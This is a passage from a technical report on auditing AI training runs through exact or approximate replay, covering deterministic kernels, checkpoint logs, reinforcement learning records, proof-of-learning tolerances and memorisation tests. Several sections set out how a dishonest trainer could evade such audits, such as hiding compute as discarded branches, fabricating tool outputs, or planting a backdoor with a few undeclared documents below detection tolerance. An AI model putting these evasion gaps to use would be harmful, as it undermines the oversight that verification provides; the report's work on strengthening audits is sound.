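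The first mismatch shows where a fault appeared but not whether software or hardware caused it, so engineers test the operation further. A race condition can occur on any machine, while a defective chip gives wrong results on one machine even with the right kernel and inputs. In one incident, a job failed on 1,024 machines but ran correctly in a replay on 512, because the replay had left out the faulty machine. In another, a one-bit hardware error sent a token to the wrong part of a mixture-of-experts model. Engineers took 14 days to find the error by hand and 30 minutes with OpGuard. They spent most of those 30 minutes stress-testing the operation to confirm that the chip was at fault.

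A separate mode runs alongside production training and checks only the data that passes between machines. It has found 21 machines with silent data corruption, all of which had passed the vendors' tests. Further stress tests confirmed each case.

This mode adds about 1% or less to training time. The usual debugging mode adds 25–45%, and full coverage adds 80–95%, measured on up to 512 chips. Full coverage would add a lot of time to a whole run but would be reasonable for a disputed segment.

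OpGuard depends heavily on exactness. When Zhou and colleagues removed the deterministic settings and accepted differences of up to 0.00001, it pinpointed only 10 of the 20 faults. With a tolerance of 0.001, it pinpointed seven.

OpGuard's fingerprint combines the bits of an array with XOR, which ignores order, so swapping two rows leaves the fingerprint unchanged. This hardly matters when looking for accidental errors, but a dishonest trainer could easily design a change that the fingerprint misses, so an audit would need cryptographic hashes. An honest trainer could also turn on every deterministic setting and still produce a segment that doesn't replay, because of a race condition or similar timing error. Five of the 11 failures with detailed logs were errors of this kind.

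### Getting the same bits on a different layout

Rhyner and colleagues had a trained model answer 32 questions in PyTorch's deterministic mode and got identical answers each time they repeated the test. Three of the 32 answers changed when they processed four questions at once, and seven changed when they also split the model across four GPUs.

The first problem is that libraries split sums differently for different batch sizes. A batch-invariant kernel uses the same order of addition for every batch size, even when another order would be faster. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* drew wide attention to the approach. According to Yang and colleagues, batch invariance reduces matrix-multiplication speed by about 20% compared with NVIDIA's standard library.

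The slowdown is larger for generating text as a whole. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an overhead of 61.5% for Thinking Machines' version and 34.35% for LMSYS's own, in the text-generation software SGLang. Training should slow down less, since its large batches already keep the GPU busy without splitting sums.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built batch invariance into the training of a frontier model, DeepSeek-V4. Yang and colleagues describe the changes:

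- DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication library with its own, because the original picks kernels by a closed set of rules that depend on the batch. The new library avoids splitting a single sum wherever it can.
- In the backward pass, each processor on the GPU writes to its own buffer instead of using atomic additions. The GPU then adds the buffers in a fixed order. This uses more memory but doesn't make the processors take turns.
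- The compiler no longer uses shortcuts that change rounding.

DeepSeek's matrix multiplication reportedly matches or beats the speed of the usual split version in most major cases. This is good evidence that a frontier developer can have both run-to-run determinism and batch invariance at an acceptable speed.

Batch invariance is only part of layout invariance. It keeps each token's results the same, but the gradient for a weight is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, and data parallelism splits that sum differently when the number of GPUs changes.

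One solution is to use the same groups of tokens, and combine them in the same order, regardless of the number of GPUs. Rhyner and colleagues list a 2023 system, EasyScale, that keeps training results the same when the number of data-parallel GPUs changes and takes less than 1% extra time. For tensor parallelism, they list TBIK, a text-generation system with an overhead of 22–63%.

The data also has to stay the same. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) presents a data loader that builds identical batches for any number of GPUs, as long as the data recipe doesn't change. Without such a loader, an auditor with a smaller cluster couldn't reproduce the run, even with exact arithmetic.

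### Getting the same bits on another maker's chips

Matrix units from different makers round at different points, so to get identical results across them, a developer has to keep both the rounding and the order of addition the same, or use exact summation. Donaghy and colleagues made the training of OPEN-1B reproducible across different hardware, but it took five to seven times as long as ordinary bfloat16 training.

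Exact summation adds numbers without rounding, then rounds once at the end. The true sum doesn't depend on the order of addition, so every chip that does this correctly gets the same bits. The general method needs a running total up to 4,288 bits wide for products of 64-bit numbers. Rhyner and colleagues cite a version that made matrix multiplication up to 16 times slower.

CertiSum avoids much of this overhead for MXFP4, the four-bit format. Rhyner and colleagues noticed that ordinary 32-bit addition is often already exact for inputs this simple.

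To see why, suppose that every block's shared scale is 1. Doubling the format's possible values gives whole numbers from −12 to 12, so every product of two values is a whole number of quarters. A 32-bit floating-point number can hold any whole number up to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) exactly. If *aₖ* and *bₖ* are the doubled values and

T = Σₖ |*aₖbₖ*| < 2²⁴,

then no partial sum can go over the limit, whatever order the chip adds in. It never has to round, and every order gives the same bits.

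For example, doubling the rows (1.5, 3, −2) and (2, 0.5, 6) gives (3, 6, −4) and (4, 1, 12). The products are 12, 6 and −48, which add up to −30, and dividing by 4 gives −7.5. T is 12 + 6 + 48 = 66, so the sum is safe. Even 4,096 products, all as large as possible, have a T of only 589,824.

T can exceed the limit because real blocks have different scales. If one block's scale is 1,024 times another's, the common unit has to suit the smaller scale, which makes the whole numbers in the larger-scale block 1,024 times bigger.

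Calculating T for every output would take about as much work as the multiplication itself. Instead, CertiSum computes three values for each row while it converts the numbers to four bits: the sum of the absolute values (L), the largest absolute value (M) and the sum of the squares (Q). T can't be larger than any of LₐM_b, MₐL_b and √(QₐQ_b). In the example, these limits are 156, 102 and about 99. The smallest is well above the true value of 66, but it is enough to certify the result.

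CertiSum then works through up to four stages:

1. It multiplies the matrices with the chip's own fast matrix unit and checks each output with the row figures.
2. If that fails, it calculates the same bounds for each block of 32 numbers and adds them up, which gives a tighter limit.
3. If that also fails, it multiplies the absolute values, which gives T almost exactly.
4. It recalculates any output that is still uncertified, using shorter sums, 64-bit numbers or integers, so that nothing rounds until the end.

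A failed check doesn't mean the fast answer was wrong, only that CertiSum couldn't be sure it was right.

To make results independent of the layout, CertiSum assigns numbers to blocks by their position in the whole matrix, so splitting the matrix differently between GPUs doesn't change the scales. The GPUs exchange exact partial sums and round only after adding all of them.

Rhyner and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200, using one GPU and then four. They ran the test on web text and again on computer code. The losses were identical at every step, as were the final weights and optimizer states. Under the same conditions, the makers' own kernels had given different results from the first step.

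In a second test, the layout changed every 40 steps, between one, two and four AMD GPUs and between data, tensor and context parallelism (which divides a long text among GPUs). The run matched an uninterrupted one-GPU run bit for bit. No test covered both changes at once, because the four-GPU layout in the first test didn't split any sums between GPUs. The mathematical argument applies to both, but other parts of the software could differ on a larger cluster.

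CertiSum increased the time per step on AMD GPUs by 11.8–60.5% for larger inputs and 15.4–77.3% for smaller ones, compared with the same four-bit training without exact sums. At least 99.2% of matrix-multiplication results on web text fit within the 24-bit limit, but CertiSum sends attention and nearly all the weight gradients, which together make up 46–68% of the matrix arithmetic, straight to the slower exact kernels.

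The cost also depends on the data. Switching from web text to code made CertiSum's steps 16–22% longer but hardly affected ordinary training.

Many trainers still use bfloat16. For larger inputs, CertiSum took 0.81 to 1.00 times as long as ordinary bfloat16 training, because four-bit arithmetic is much faster. A trainer who moves from bfloat16 to four-bit training with CertiSum could therefore get cross-hardware reproducibility without losing speed, but one who already uses four bits would give up a good part of the speed gained over bfloat16.

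The method won't transfer easily to bfloat16. The product of two bfloat16 numbers can need 16 significant bits, which leaves little room within the 24-bit limit for adding thousands of them. Rhyner and colleagues expect even the eight-bit version of the format to fail the fast checks more often.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers usually follow the main training run with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model therefore produces its own training data, which depends on how its arithmetic is rounded.

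Reinforcement learning for language models normally uses two separate programs. A sampler writes the text one token at a time, and a training engine later processes whole texts in batches and calculates how likely the model was to write each token. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* that the two programs can give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights.

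Many training methods multiply the update for each token by the ratio of these two probabilities. With identical weights the ratio should be exactly 1. If the sampler assigns a token a probability of 0.50 and the training engine assigns it 0.48, the ratio is 0.96, and the model learns as if a slightly different model had written the text. Zhang and colleagues warn that the gap builds up in long exchanges and can destabilise training.

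Using batch-invariant kernels in both the sampler and the training engine removes the mismatch between them. Zhang and colleagues got exactly zero mismatch on Google's TPUs. *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, from the vLLM project, describes the same result on Qwen3 1.7B, with the open-source program vLLM as the sampler and TorchTitan as the training engine. Rhyner and colleagues list an overhead of 25% for IsoExec, another system that makes the two agree.

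Even if the two programs agree, the whole run is repeatable only if the sampler also chooses the same tokens each time. Suppose the sampler picks "yes" if a random number is below the probability of "yes", and the random number is 0.5. If rounding changes the probability from 0.50001 in the first run to 0.49999 in the second, the second run continues with a different word. The rest of the answer, its score and the next update can then change too. In ordinary training, the same rounding difference would take many steps to have a visible effect.

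A repeatable sampler needs fixed seeds, and it needs batch-invariant kernels because the number of texts it handles at once depends on which ones finish first. An example in vLLM's guide combines these with Megatron's deterministic mode to repeat a reinforcement-learning run bit for bit on a model with 500 million weights.

No engine can regenerate data that came from outside the run, so the trainer has to record it in full. This data may include web search results, the outcome of a program that timed out on a busy machine, replies from another company's model that no longer exists, and people's ratings of some of the answers. If sampling and training run at the same time, the trainer also has to record which version of the weights generated each text and which texts went into each batch, because both depend on timing.

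With such a record, an auditor can feed in the saved tool outputs, check that the recorded weights produce the recorded answers, and repeat the update. Without a repeatable sampler, a trainer could insert its own text and claim that the model generated it. Outside inputs remain a weak point because an auditor can rerun a calculator but not last year's web search. A dishonest trainer could make up search results to steer the model's output and publish commitments to them as genuine.

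### Guarantees and costs

Some of these overheads apply to a whole training step and others to one operation or to generating text, so they aren't directly comparable.

| Guarantee | Method | Tested on | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run determinism | ByteDance's deterministic settings | Production training | Under 0.01% of step time |
| Run-to-run determinism | NVIDIA's Megatron Core | Training in eight-bit and four-bit formats | About 2% |
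| Run-to-run determinism, attention backward pass only | FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode | H800 GPUs | Up to 37.9% lower throughput |
| Run-to-run determinism, attention backward pass only | DASH | H800 GPUs | Up to 1.28 times as fast as FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode |
| Run-to-run determinism and batch invariance | DeepSeek's own kernels | Training of DeepSeek-V4 | Little or none for matrix multiplication in most cases |
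| Batch invariance when generating text | SGLang | Finished models | 34.35% |
| Same results for any number of data-parallel GPUs | EasyScale | GPUs of one type | Under 1% |
| Layout invariance | CertiSum | 200 steps on one to four AMD GPUs | 11.8–60.5% for larger inputs, 15.4–77.3% for smaller ones |
| Cross-hardware reproducibility | CertiSum | 200 steps on one and four GPUs from AMD and NVIDIA | As above, measured on AMD |
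| Agreement between sampler and training engine | IsoExec | Reinforcement learning | 25% |

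## What do crashes, rollbacks and restarts do to the record of a run?

Large training runs stop every few hours, and the biggest stop several times an hour. Trainers also stop them deliberately, to change the code or to go back and redo part of the run. The final weights come from one path through this history, and an auditor can replay it only if the trainer recorded where each restart began and what changed.

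### How often runs stop

When Meta trained its OPT-175B model on 992 GPUs, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. *OPT* (2022), the company's report on the model, estimates another 70 or more automatic restarts, so the run stopped nearly twice a day. Llama 3's cluster had more than 16 times as many GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, 47 of them planned. The other 419 came about once every three hours.

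Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. At the per-GPU failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every 50 minutes, so their estimate implies that GPUs in the larger cluster also fail more often. If every GPU has to restart together, recovery takes up to ten minutes, which can leave only eight of every 18 minutes for training. Silent data corruption causes only a few percent of interruptions.

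Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 chips and had hardware interruptions several times an hour. Google reports that the chips still spent 93.4% of the time computing. Jouppi and colleagues put the run's goodput, the share of its capacity that went into useful progress, at 93%, compared with 97% for the first Gemini models. But about 4.5% of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks made while debugging the model. Excluding those steps lowers the useful share to about 89% (0.934 × 0.955).

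Many stops are unrelated to broken hardware. Wan and colleagues describe a ByteDance job on 1,000 GPUs that needed 28 launches in ten days. Across the company's training jobs over three months, 17.3% of recorded incidents were manual restarts to change code or data. In two long jobs on 9,600 GPUs, code changes made during training raised hardware efficiency to 1.25 and 1.58 times its initial level.

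Engineers improve performance with new kernels and layouts, which can also change how numbers are rounded. A training transcript therefore needs to include every version of the code and the step at which each took effect. ByteDance stores all changes in a database and often delays those that aren't urgent until the next failure, so a restart after a hardware crash may also introduce new code.

### What a checkpoint has to hold

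CertiSum's stop-and-resume test showed that a run can resume exactly, but the trainer has to save everything the next step depends on. *CropCop* (2026), a paper on a small plant-disease classifier trained in short sessions, gives an unusually complete list of what to save. The table adds what a language-model run may also need.

| Saved state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Training has to start again |
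| Optimizer state | Updates have the wrong size until the running figures build up again |
| Step count and learning-rate schedule | The learning rate jumps to the wrong value |
| Random-number state | Dropout switches off different parts of the network, and the data may come in a different order |
| Data position | The model sees some documents twice or misses some |
| Partly filled buffers | Some text disappears, and later training sequences begin and end at different words |
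| Loss scale | The software may skip different updates |
| Quantization history | Low-precision numbers get different scales and round differently |
| Code version and settings | The same state leads to different updates |

The optimizer state takes up most of the checkpoint, and the checkpointing paper *DataStates-LLM* (2026) stresses that a trainer can't leave it out. Adam's momentum *m* and variance *v* are running averages that start at zero, so Adam corrects for the low start by dividing them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ, where *t* is the number of updates so far. Common decay rates are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95.

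If a restart loses both averages, the first step with gradient *g* sets *m* to 0.1*g* and *v* to 0.05*g*², which Adam corrects to *g* and *g*². It then divides *g* by the square root of *g*², so every weight moves by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. If the trainer restores the averages but resets *t* to 1, Adam multiplies *m* by 10 and *v* by 20. The update is then 10/√20, or about 2.2, times the correct size.

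Training teams sometimes discard the optimizer state on purpose. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes how the team switched its flagship, which has 375 billion weights, to a new data mixture partway through pre-training. The team kept the weights, dropped the optimizer state, and raised the learning rate from almost zero over the next 1,000 steps. An auditor who loaded the old optimizer state at that point would get different weights from those in the original run.

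The loss scale matters in float16, one of the two common 16-bit formats, because small gradients can round to zero. The software multiplies the loss by this scale, a large number, before the backward pass and divides the gradients by it afterwards. If a gradient overflows, the software skips the update and lowers the scale. *CropCop* records ten such skips. If a restart resets the scale to its default, the software may skip updates that an uninterrupted run would have made. Bfloat16 usually doesn't need a loss scale, but some eight-bit training software sets its scales from the largest values in recent steps, so it has to restore those values after a restart too.

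Some checkpointing methods can restart a run from a state it never passed through. To reduce storage, *LayerCheck* (2026) saves fast-changing layers more often than slow ones. After a crash, it combines the latest saved copy of each layer and resumes from the next step. One layer might come from step 1,000 and another from step 960. No training step produced that combination, so an auditor can't reach it by replaying the run. The auditor can only check that each layer matches its saved copy, then begin a new segment from the combination.

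### Continuing with fewer chips

In elastic training, a job continues on the remaining chips when some fail. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on about 98,000 GPUs, divided into 12 data-parallel replicas (copies of the model) of 8,192 GPUs each. If a GPU fails, its replica goes offline and the other 11 keep training. The whole cluster stalls for about three minutes per failure instead of ten, which raises the estimated share of time spent training from 44% to 80%.

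With one replica missing, each step uses 11/12 of the usual data. The gradient averages fewer examples, so it is noisier. The cluster also adds up the partial gradients in a different order. The trainer may lower the learning rate to compensate for the smaller batch. The rule that worked best in Meta's tests multiplies the rate by the square root of the fraction of replicas that are healthy, here √(11/12), or about 0.96.

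In a run with 12 replicas, a returning replica copies the current weights and optimizer state from a healthy one while the others compute the next step. It contributes a gradient of zero to that step, and all 12 finish with the same weights. An auditor has to know that only 11 replicas computed gradients for that step, because dividing the sum by 12 instead of 11 would make the average gradient about 8% too small.

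Meta's system trains on each batch exactly once. It saves every replica's position in the data at every step, so a returning replica can continue where it stopped. But it doesn't preserve which batches are used together in the same step. A replica that misses 30 steps will stay 30 batches behind the others unless they fail too. To replay a step, an auditor therefore needs to know which replicas took part and which batch each one used.

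To test whether losing replicas harms the model, Salpekar and colleagues trained smaller models on 256 GPUs and removed replicas. The loss fluctuated more, but they found no lasting difference, even when three replicas were missing for 4,000 steps at a time. This is good evidence that elastic training doesn't hurt quality much, but the weights would still differ from those of a run that lost no replicas.

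Google's elastic system loses tens of seconds per interruption and runs at about 97% of normal throughput until the missing chips return. Google hasn't said whether the remaining chips take over the missing chips' share of the batch. If they do, each step uses the same data, and the main difference is the order in which numbers are added. EasyScale and similar systems can keep that order the same for data parallelism.

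Even with the same batch and exact arithmetic, the result can depend on the number of chips. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that was moved during training to another cluster, with half as many data-parallel groups. Each group then processed its part of the batch in more portions. The software used a running average over those portions to calculate a penalty for sending too many tokens to the same experts, so the move changed the penalty and slightly altered the objective being minimised.

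### Going back on purpose

Teams have long rewound training runs to get past loss spikes. Google saw about 20 spikes while training PaLM, a 2022 model with 540 billion weights. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that the team went back each time to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. Meta's OPT team also went back to earlier checkpoints but lowered the learning rate. Early in training, it also reduced the gradient clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3. Meta published the team's logbook, which lists these changes.

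Decisions like these depend on who is watching the run. *Interactive Training* (2025), which describes software for adjusting a run in progress, acknowledges that different experts may intervene differently and get different models. The software logs every intervention so that someone else can replay it.

Skipping a batch may not stop loss spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes experiments that skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average and restored an earlier optimizer state. The spikes came back later. The paper concludes that the weights and optimizer state were already unstable and that the batch only happened to come up at that point. An auditor therefore can't take a spike as proof that the skipped data was unusual.

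*K2-Horizon* describes current practice in detail. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, and an automatic monitor checked the loss every half hour. If the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and exceeded 1.2 at least once, the monitor restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble began. During the flagship's 450,000 steps of pre-training, the team went back further than the latest checkpoint 40 times, once by 4,217 steps.

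One spike sent the loss from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The team resumed the run ten times. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps, though not all at the same one. Bit-identical replays would have behaved the same way, so something differed between these attempts, probably the rounding. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but spikes soon reappeared. The team then resumed the run more than 40 times from step 200,500, but it got through only after a rollback to step 200,000.

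### A tree of checkpoints

Each time a run goes back to a checkpoint, its history branches. One branch leads to the finished model, and the trainer abandons the others. In the first phase of the K2-Horizon flagship's pre-training, 184 of 267 loss spikes were on abandoned branches. A loss curve that includes only the surviving branch makes a run look much more stable than it was.

The trainer may have to work out afterwards which checkpoints the finished model descends from. *K2-V2* (2025), an earlier report from the same university, describes how the team reconstructed a "clean" run by linking those checkpoints into one chain. Committing to the chain as it grows would be better for an audit, because a dishonest trainer who assembles the history at the end can choose which branches to mention.

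The final weights are computed only from the steps on the surviving path, so a document that appeared only on an abandoned branch played no part in that computation. The abandoned branches can still matter, because the trainer looks at them when deciding what to do next. If training is nondeterministic, a trainer could even resume from the same checkpoint repeatedly and keep whichever result it preferred.

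Branches can also merge. After pre-training, the K2-Horizon team averaged the weights of four flagship checkpoints saved 1,500 steps apart and continued training from the average. Later, it trained five specialised versions with reinforcement learning and combined their weights. To check the whole history of such a model, an auditor has to check every branch that feeds into a merge and then repeat the merge.

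### The log of a 1,000-step run

Suppose a trainer plans a run of 1,000 steps on 64 GPUs, with 448 text sequences in each batch and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Four things go wrong:

- A machine crashes after step 350, and the trainer restarts from checkpoint 300.
- After step 620, the trainer suspects that a GPU has been miscalculating since about step 540. It replaces the GPU and goes back to checkpoint 500.
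- The loss spikes at step 780. The trainer goes back to checkpoint 700 and skips the next 200 batches.
- Eight GPUs fail after step 850, and the run continues on the other 56 without going back.

The log would contain these launches:

| Launch | Starts from | Steps run | Batches used | GPUs | Steps kept | Steps discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial weights | 1–350 | 1–350 | 64 | 1–300 | 50 |
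| 2 | Checkpoint 300, launch 1 | 301–620 | 301–620 | 64 | 301–500 | 120 |
| 3 | Checkpoint 500, launch 2 | 501–780 | 501–780 | 64 | 501–700 | 80 |
| 4 | Checkpoint 700, launch 3 | 701–850 | 901–1,050 | 64 | 701–850 | 0 |
| 4, continued | State after step 850 | 851–1,000 | 1,051–1,200 | 56 | 851–1,000 | 0 |

For each launch, the auditor would also need:

- the hash of the full starting state, including the optimizer, random-number generators, data position and buffers
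- the identity of each GPU and the layout, with the step at which either changed
- the versions of the code and libraries, and settings such as the learning rate
- the contents of each batch, in order, and a list of skipped batches
- the loss at each step, and the hash of every checkpoint with the time the trainer published it
- the reason the launch ended

A step number alone doesn't identify a checkpoint. Launches 2 and 3 both saved one at step 600, and only launch 3's is on the surviving path. Step numbers also don't always match batch numbers, since step 701 used batch 901. Batches 701 to 780 were used only on an abandoned branch, and batches 781 to 900 never reached the model.

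The number of GPUs drops from 64 to 56 at step 850, halfway between checkpoints 800 and 900. Each GPU handles seven sequences per step before the change and eight after it. Unless the software has layout invariance, the auditor has to replay the first 50 steps with the 64-GPU layout and the next 50 with the 56-GPU layout.

After the suspected GPU fault, the trainer went back to checkpoint 500 because it believed the errors started later. If they actually started at step 450, the surviving path contains them, and a correct replay of steps 401 to 500 won't match checkpoint 500. The auditor should probably check that segment first.

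The cluster ran 1,250 steps to produce a 1,000-step model, so it discarded 20% of the steps it ran. If a step takes eight seconds on 64 GPUs, and proportionally longer on 56, the 1,000 steps kept took 142 GPU-hours and the 250 discarded took 36. Three restarts of ten minutes each would add 32 GPU-hours of idle time, bringing the total to 210. An auditor who calculated the compute from the finished model's step count would leave about a third of that total unexplained.

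A dishonest trainer could use this gap to train something else and log the time as a discarded branch or a slow restart. Each discarded branch starts from a checkpoint on the surviving path, so the auditor can replay it. But 150 of the 250 discarded steps came after the last checkpoint on their branch, so the auditor could compare the replay of those steps only with the logged losses, not with saved weights.

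Keeping every checkpoint takes a lot of storage. If the K2-Horizon flagship's weights and the two values Adam stores for each weight take 32 bits each, a checkpoint is about 4.5 terabytes. Saving one every 250 steps along the surviving path of pre-training would produce 1,800 checkpoints, or about eight petabytes. The team deleted most of them, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps, which cuts the total to about 400 terabytes. But to check a single segment, an auditor would then have to replay 5,000 steps, about 1.1% of pre-training, and reproduce any restarts in that segment.

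## Can an auditor replay a run approximately and still detect a false account?

An auditor who compares weights instead of hashes can tolerate small rounding differences. On small models, this comparison usually exposes an account that is false for a large part of the run. It is much weaker against a trainer who adds a little undeclared data to a few segments, because the effect on the weights may be smaller than the tolerance and the auditor probably won't replay those segments.

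### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed approximate replay to settle disputes over stolen models. If two companies claim the same weights, the one that trained them should be able to show how it produced them.

The trainer saves the weights every *k* steps. It also records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. It then encrypts the record so that only the auditor can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp.

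The auditor first checks the starting weights, which should either look like random numbers from the declared distribution or come from an earlier model with its own proof. This stops a trainer from presenting nearly finished weights as a random starting point. On a small image classifier, the weights no longer passed as random after an average of seven training steps.

Next, the auditor replays chosen segments. A segment passes if

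d(W′, W) ≤ δ,

where W′ is the replayed endpoint, W is the recorded one, d is a measure of distance and δ is the tolerance. A common choice for d is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the weights.

In each pass through the data, the auditor replays the segments in which the weights moved furthest, because a jump between two unrelated checkpoints is usually larger than an honest update. When Jia and colleagues joined the records of two separate runs, one check per pass was enough to find the join. The same number of random checks would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

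### Setting the tolerance from honest noise

To calibrate the tolerance, Jia and colleagues measured two distances. One was the largest error in any honest replay. The other, d_ref, was the distance between two models trained independently on the same data, with different starting weights and data orders. The tolerance has to lie between them:

largest honest error < δ < d_ref.

Whether a tolerance can separate honest accounts from false ones depends on the length of the replayed segment. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, replaying one step gave an error of about 0.001 × d_ref. Replaying all 78,000 steps gave 0.96 × d_ref, even with the same starting weights and data order. Rounding differences had grown until the honest replay was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model, so no tolerance could have separated them.

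Deterministic settings reduced the error for the whole run to 0.57 × d_ref on this classifier but didn't help on a larger one. Shorter segments worked better. With a checkpoint after each pass through the data (about every 390 steps), the error stayed well below d_ref.

The upper limit makes sense for ownership disputes, where the question is whether two models are related at all, but it is far too loose for an audit of training data. If a trainer adds a few documents to a segment, the result will be much closer to an honest replay than to an unrelated model, so the auditor has to set the tolerance just above the variation between honest replays.

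Choi and colleagues express the error relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. If A is the recorded start, B the recorded end and B′ the replayed end, a segment passes if

‖B′ − B‖ / ½(‖B′ − A‖ + ‖B − A‖) < ε,

where ε is the tolerance on this scale. If the weights moved about 10 units and the replay ended 0.1 units from the recorded endpoint, the error is 1%. This makes it easier to compare early segments, in which the weights move a long way, with late ones.

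Calibrating the test on honest runs doesn't establish how it performs against someone determined to cheat. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) note in *SciCheck* that later research found records that pass proof-of-learning but take less work to produce than honest training.

### Too tight or too loose

Suppose honest replays end within 0.2% of the recorded endpoint on the trainer's type of GPU and within 3% on another type. Suppose also that training on some undeclared documents would move the endpoint by 2%. With a tolerance of 0.5%, the auditor detects the documents but rejects an honest trainer if the replay runs on the other type of GPU. With a tolerance of 5%, the auditor accepts the honest trainer but misses the undeclared documents.

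These figures are made up, but the problem occurs in practice. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same model on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings, and the results still diverged. Because of this divergence, they consider approximate comparisons of weights too easy to exploit and developed a method for exact matching instead.

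Even on a single pair of machines, honest noise can vary a lot from step to step. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, studied a form of training that protects the privacy of individual records. The GPU shortens the gradient of each example to a maximum length C and averages the results, and the system then adds random noise. To check the GPU, a trusted execution environment on the CPU recalculates the averaged gradient for a random 10% of steps. It measures the discrepancy as

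z = ‖g_GPU − g_CPU‖ / C.

On most steps z was tiny, but on a few it was more than ten times larger, typically when an example's gradient was close to the maximum length. A tolerance near the usual value would stop honest runs on those few steps, but a tolerance high enough to allow them would let a dishonest trainer deviate by that much on every step.

Ge and colleagues deal with this by having the system add up the discrepancies from all the checked steps and stop the run if the total gets too high. If a single discrepancy is unusually large, the CPU repeats the calculation at 64-bit precision. It accepts the step only if the GPU's answer is close to this result, and it allows only a limited number of such exceptions.

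A trainer who deviates by just under the threshold every time soon uses up the budget, while an honest run uses only a small part of it. The system decides whether to check a step only after the GPU has submitted its answer, so the trainer can't save its deviations for unchecked steps. In the GPT-2 tests, the deviations hidden within the tolerance could add up to at most 9.5 × C over the run, with a 5% chance that the bound fails. Since no averaged gradient can be longer than C, this equals about ten gradients of maximum length in a run of thousands of steps.

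This seems clearly better than a fixed tolerance, but the bound limits only the size of the deviations, not what a trainer could do to the model with them. Ge and colleagues studied those effects only by experiment. The auditor also has to recalibrate for each combination of GPU and trusted processor, and longer runs need larger budgets. A large cluster that changes its layout after a failure would probably need a new calibration too.

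An auditor can also compare results more often. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each operation, so less rounding error builds up before each comparison. It covers only the use of finished models, not training.

### Testing what the model has memorised

Proof-of-training-data, the method of Choi and colleagues, adds a test that doesn't depend on matching weights. A language model predicts text it has recently trained on a little better than text it has never seen. For a passage *x* and a model with weights W, they measure this as

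M(x, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on *x*,

where held-out text is text the trainer set aside and never used for training. If the average loss on held-out text is 3.2 and the loss on the passage is 3.1, M is 0.1.

Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, M peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on a passage, then gradually declined. An auditor can therefore test whether a checkpoint came from training on the declared text by measuring M before and after each segment. Ordinary rounding differences hardly affect the result, and the auditor doesn't have to repeat any training.

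The pattern also appeared in published Pythia models with up to one billion weights, and it was clearer in the larger ones. It became hard to see near the end of training in the smallest model, which has 70 million weights.

The test takes little compute because a sample of 1% of each segment's text is usually enough. The auditor measures the loss on this sample at the checkpoints before and after the segment, and on two other samples of the same size, one of held-out text and one from the rest of the training data. Each of these four measurements needs only a forward pass, which takes about a third as much compute as a training step. The total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3% of the original training compute.

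Choi and colleagues tie the random seed to the data to stop a trainer from looking for a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints. The trainer hashes every document, combines the hashes with a short random number, and hashes the result to get the seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character in one document gives a completely different order, which the memorisation test can detect. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the trainer doesn't know the data in advance.

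The memorisation test can also show whether a trainer left out some of the declared data, since a skipped passage looks like held-out text. Suppose 10% of held-out passages fall below a certain level of memorisation, but only 1% of the segment's passages do. If the trainer had skipped a share κ of the segment, at least 10% of the skipped passages should fall below that level. So 0.1κ is at most 0.01, and κ is at most 10%. On GPT-2, this method could tell complete segments from ones with 5% of the data missing, but its limits on κ were much looser on the smallest Pythia model.

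### Why a few added examples can escape

The memorisation test can't detect undeclared text because the auditor doesn't have that text to test, so the auditor has to rely on replay. Choi and colleagues added data to one segment of the GPT-2 run, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% computer code. In both cases the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and a replay with only the declared data ended further from the recorded weights than repeated honest runs did. On the smallest Pythia model, replay also detected an addition of one thirty-second (about 3%).

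A trainer may be able to plant a backdoor with far less data than the smallest addition tested. A segment of the GPT-2 run contains about 490 million tokens. A hundred extra documents of 1,000 tokens each would add 0.02% to that, about 1/150 of the smallest addition tested. The weights would probably move by a normal amount, so the auditor would have no particular reason to choose that segment. Even if the auditor replayed it, the difference might be within the tolerance.

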